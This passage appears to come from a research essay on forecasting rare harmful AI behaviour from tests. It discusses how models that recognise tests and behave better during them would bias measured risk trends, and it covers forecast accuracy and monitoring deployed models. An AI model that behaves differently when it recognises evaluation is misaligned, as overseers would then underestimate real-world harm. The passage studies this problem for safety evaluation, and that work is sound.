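If models behaved better when they recognised a test, the effect on a fitted trend would depend on how recognition changes with size. Suppose three models of increasing size would all do something harmful in 10% of real cases, but never when they recognise a test. If they recognise 0%, 50% and 90% of the tests, the measured rates are 10%, 5% and 1%, and a researcher would see a steep improvement where there was none. If all three recognised half the tests, every measured rate would be half its true value, and the slope on logarithmic axes would be correct. Constant recognition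 is therefore enough for an accurate slope, but the danger would still be underestimated unless recognition had no effect on behaviour.

Holding out the largest models wouldn't reveal this problem, because the held-out measurements would have the same bias. Researchers would have to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, or vary how recognisable the same tests are as tests and see whether the rate of harmful behaviour changes.

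### Short forecasts and long arguments

A team can use Wu and Wei's formula to estimate how many labels to buy for its next probe, provided it has fitted the constants to similar models. If the forecast is wrong, the team finds out within days and buys more labels. A developer can use the over-optimization curve to guess when to stop training, then check the guess with fresh human comparisons. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are often off by a factor of ten, but they were still useful for deciding which of two models should generate attacks on a third. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the choice made a large difference, it was correct 79% of the time.

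Safety arguments usually depend on further assumptions. To conclude from a million test queries that a model is safe for a billion real ones, a developer has to assume that the tail keeps its shape over another factor of a thousand, that real users resemble the testers, and that the model doesn't behave differently when tested. The longest forecasts by Jones and colleagues also extended about a thousandfold, but only to queries from the same source. The argument that superhuman systems will fail more by accident than by design assumes that the trend in incoherence will continue under training methods that don't exist yet. A co-author of the incoherence paper replied to RobertM that measured trends are still a better guide to such systems than thought experiments. That may be true of trends that are stable across existing models, but the trend in incoherence with model size is not stable.

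Developers can sometimes replace one long forecast with many short ones. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest value of p while a model is in use and updating the forecast as queries arrive. If the tail is heavier than expected, the developer could restrict the model before the behaviour becomes common. This works for harms that build up gradually or are tolerable a few times, but not for harms that would be catastrophic the first time.
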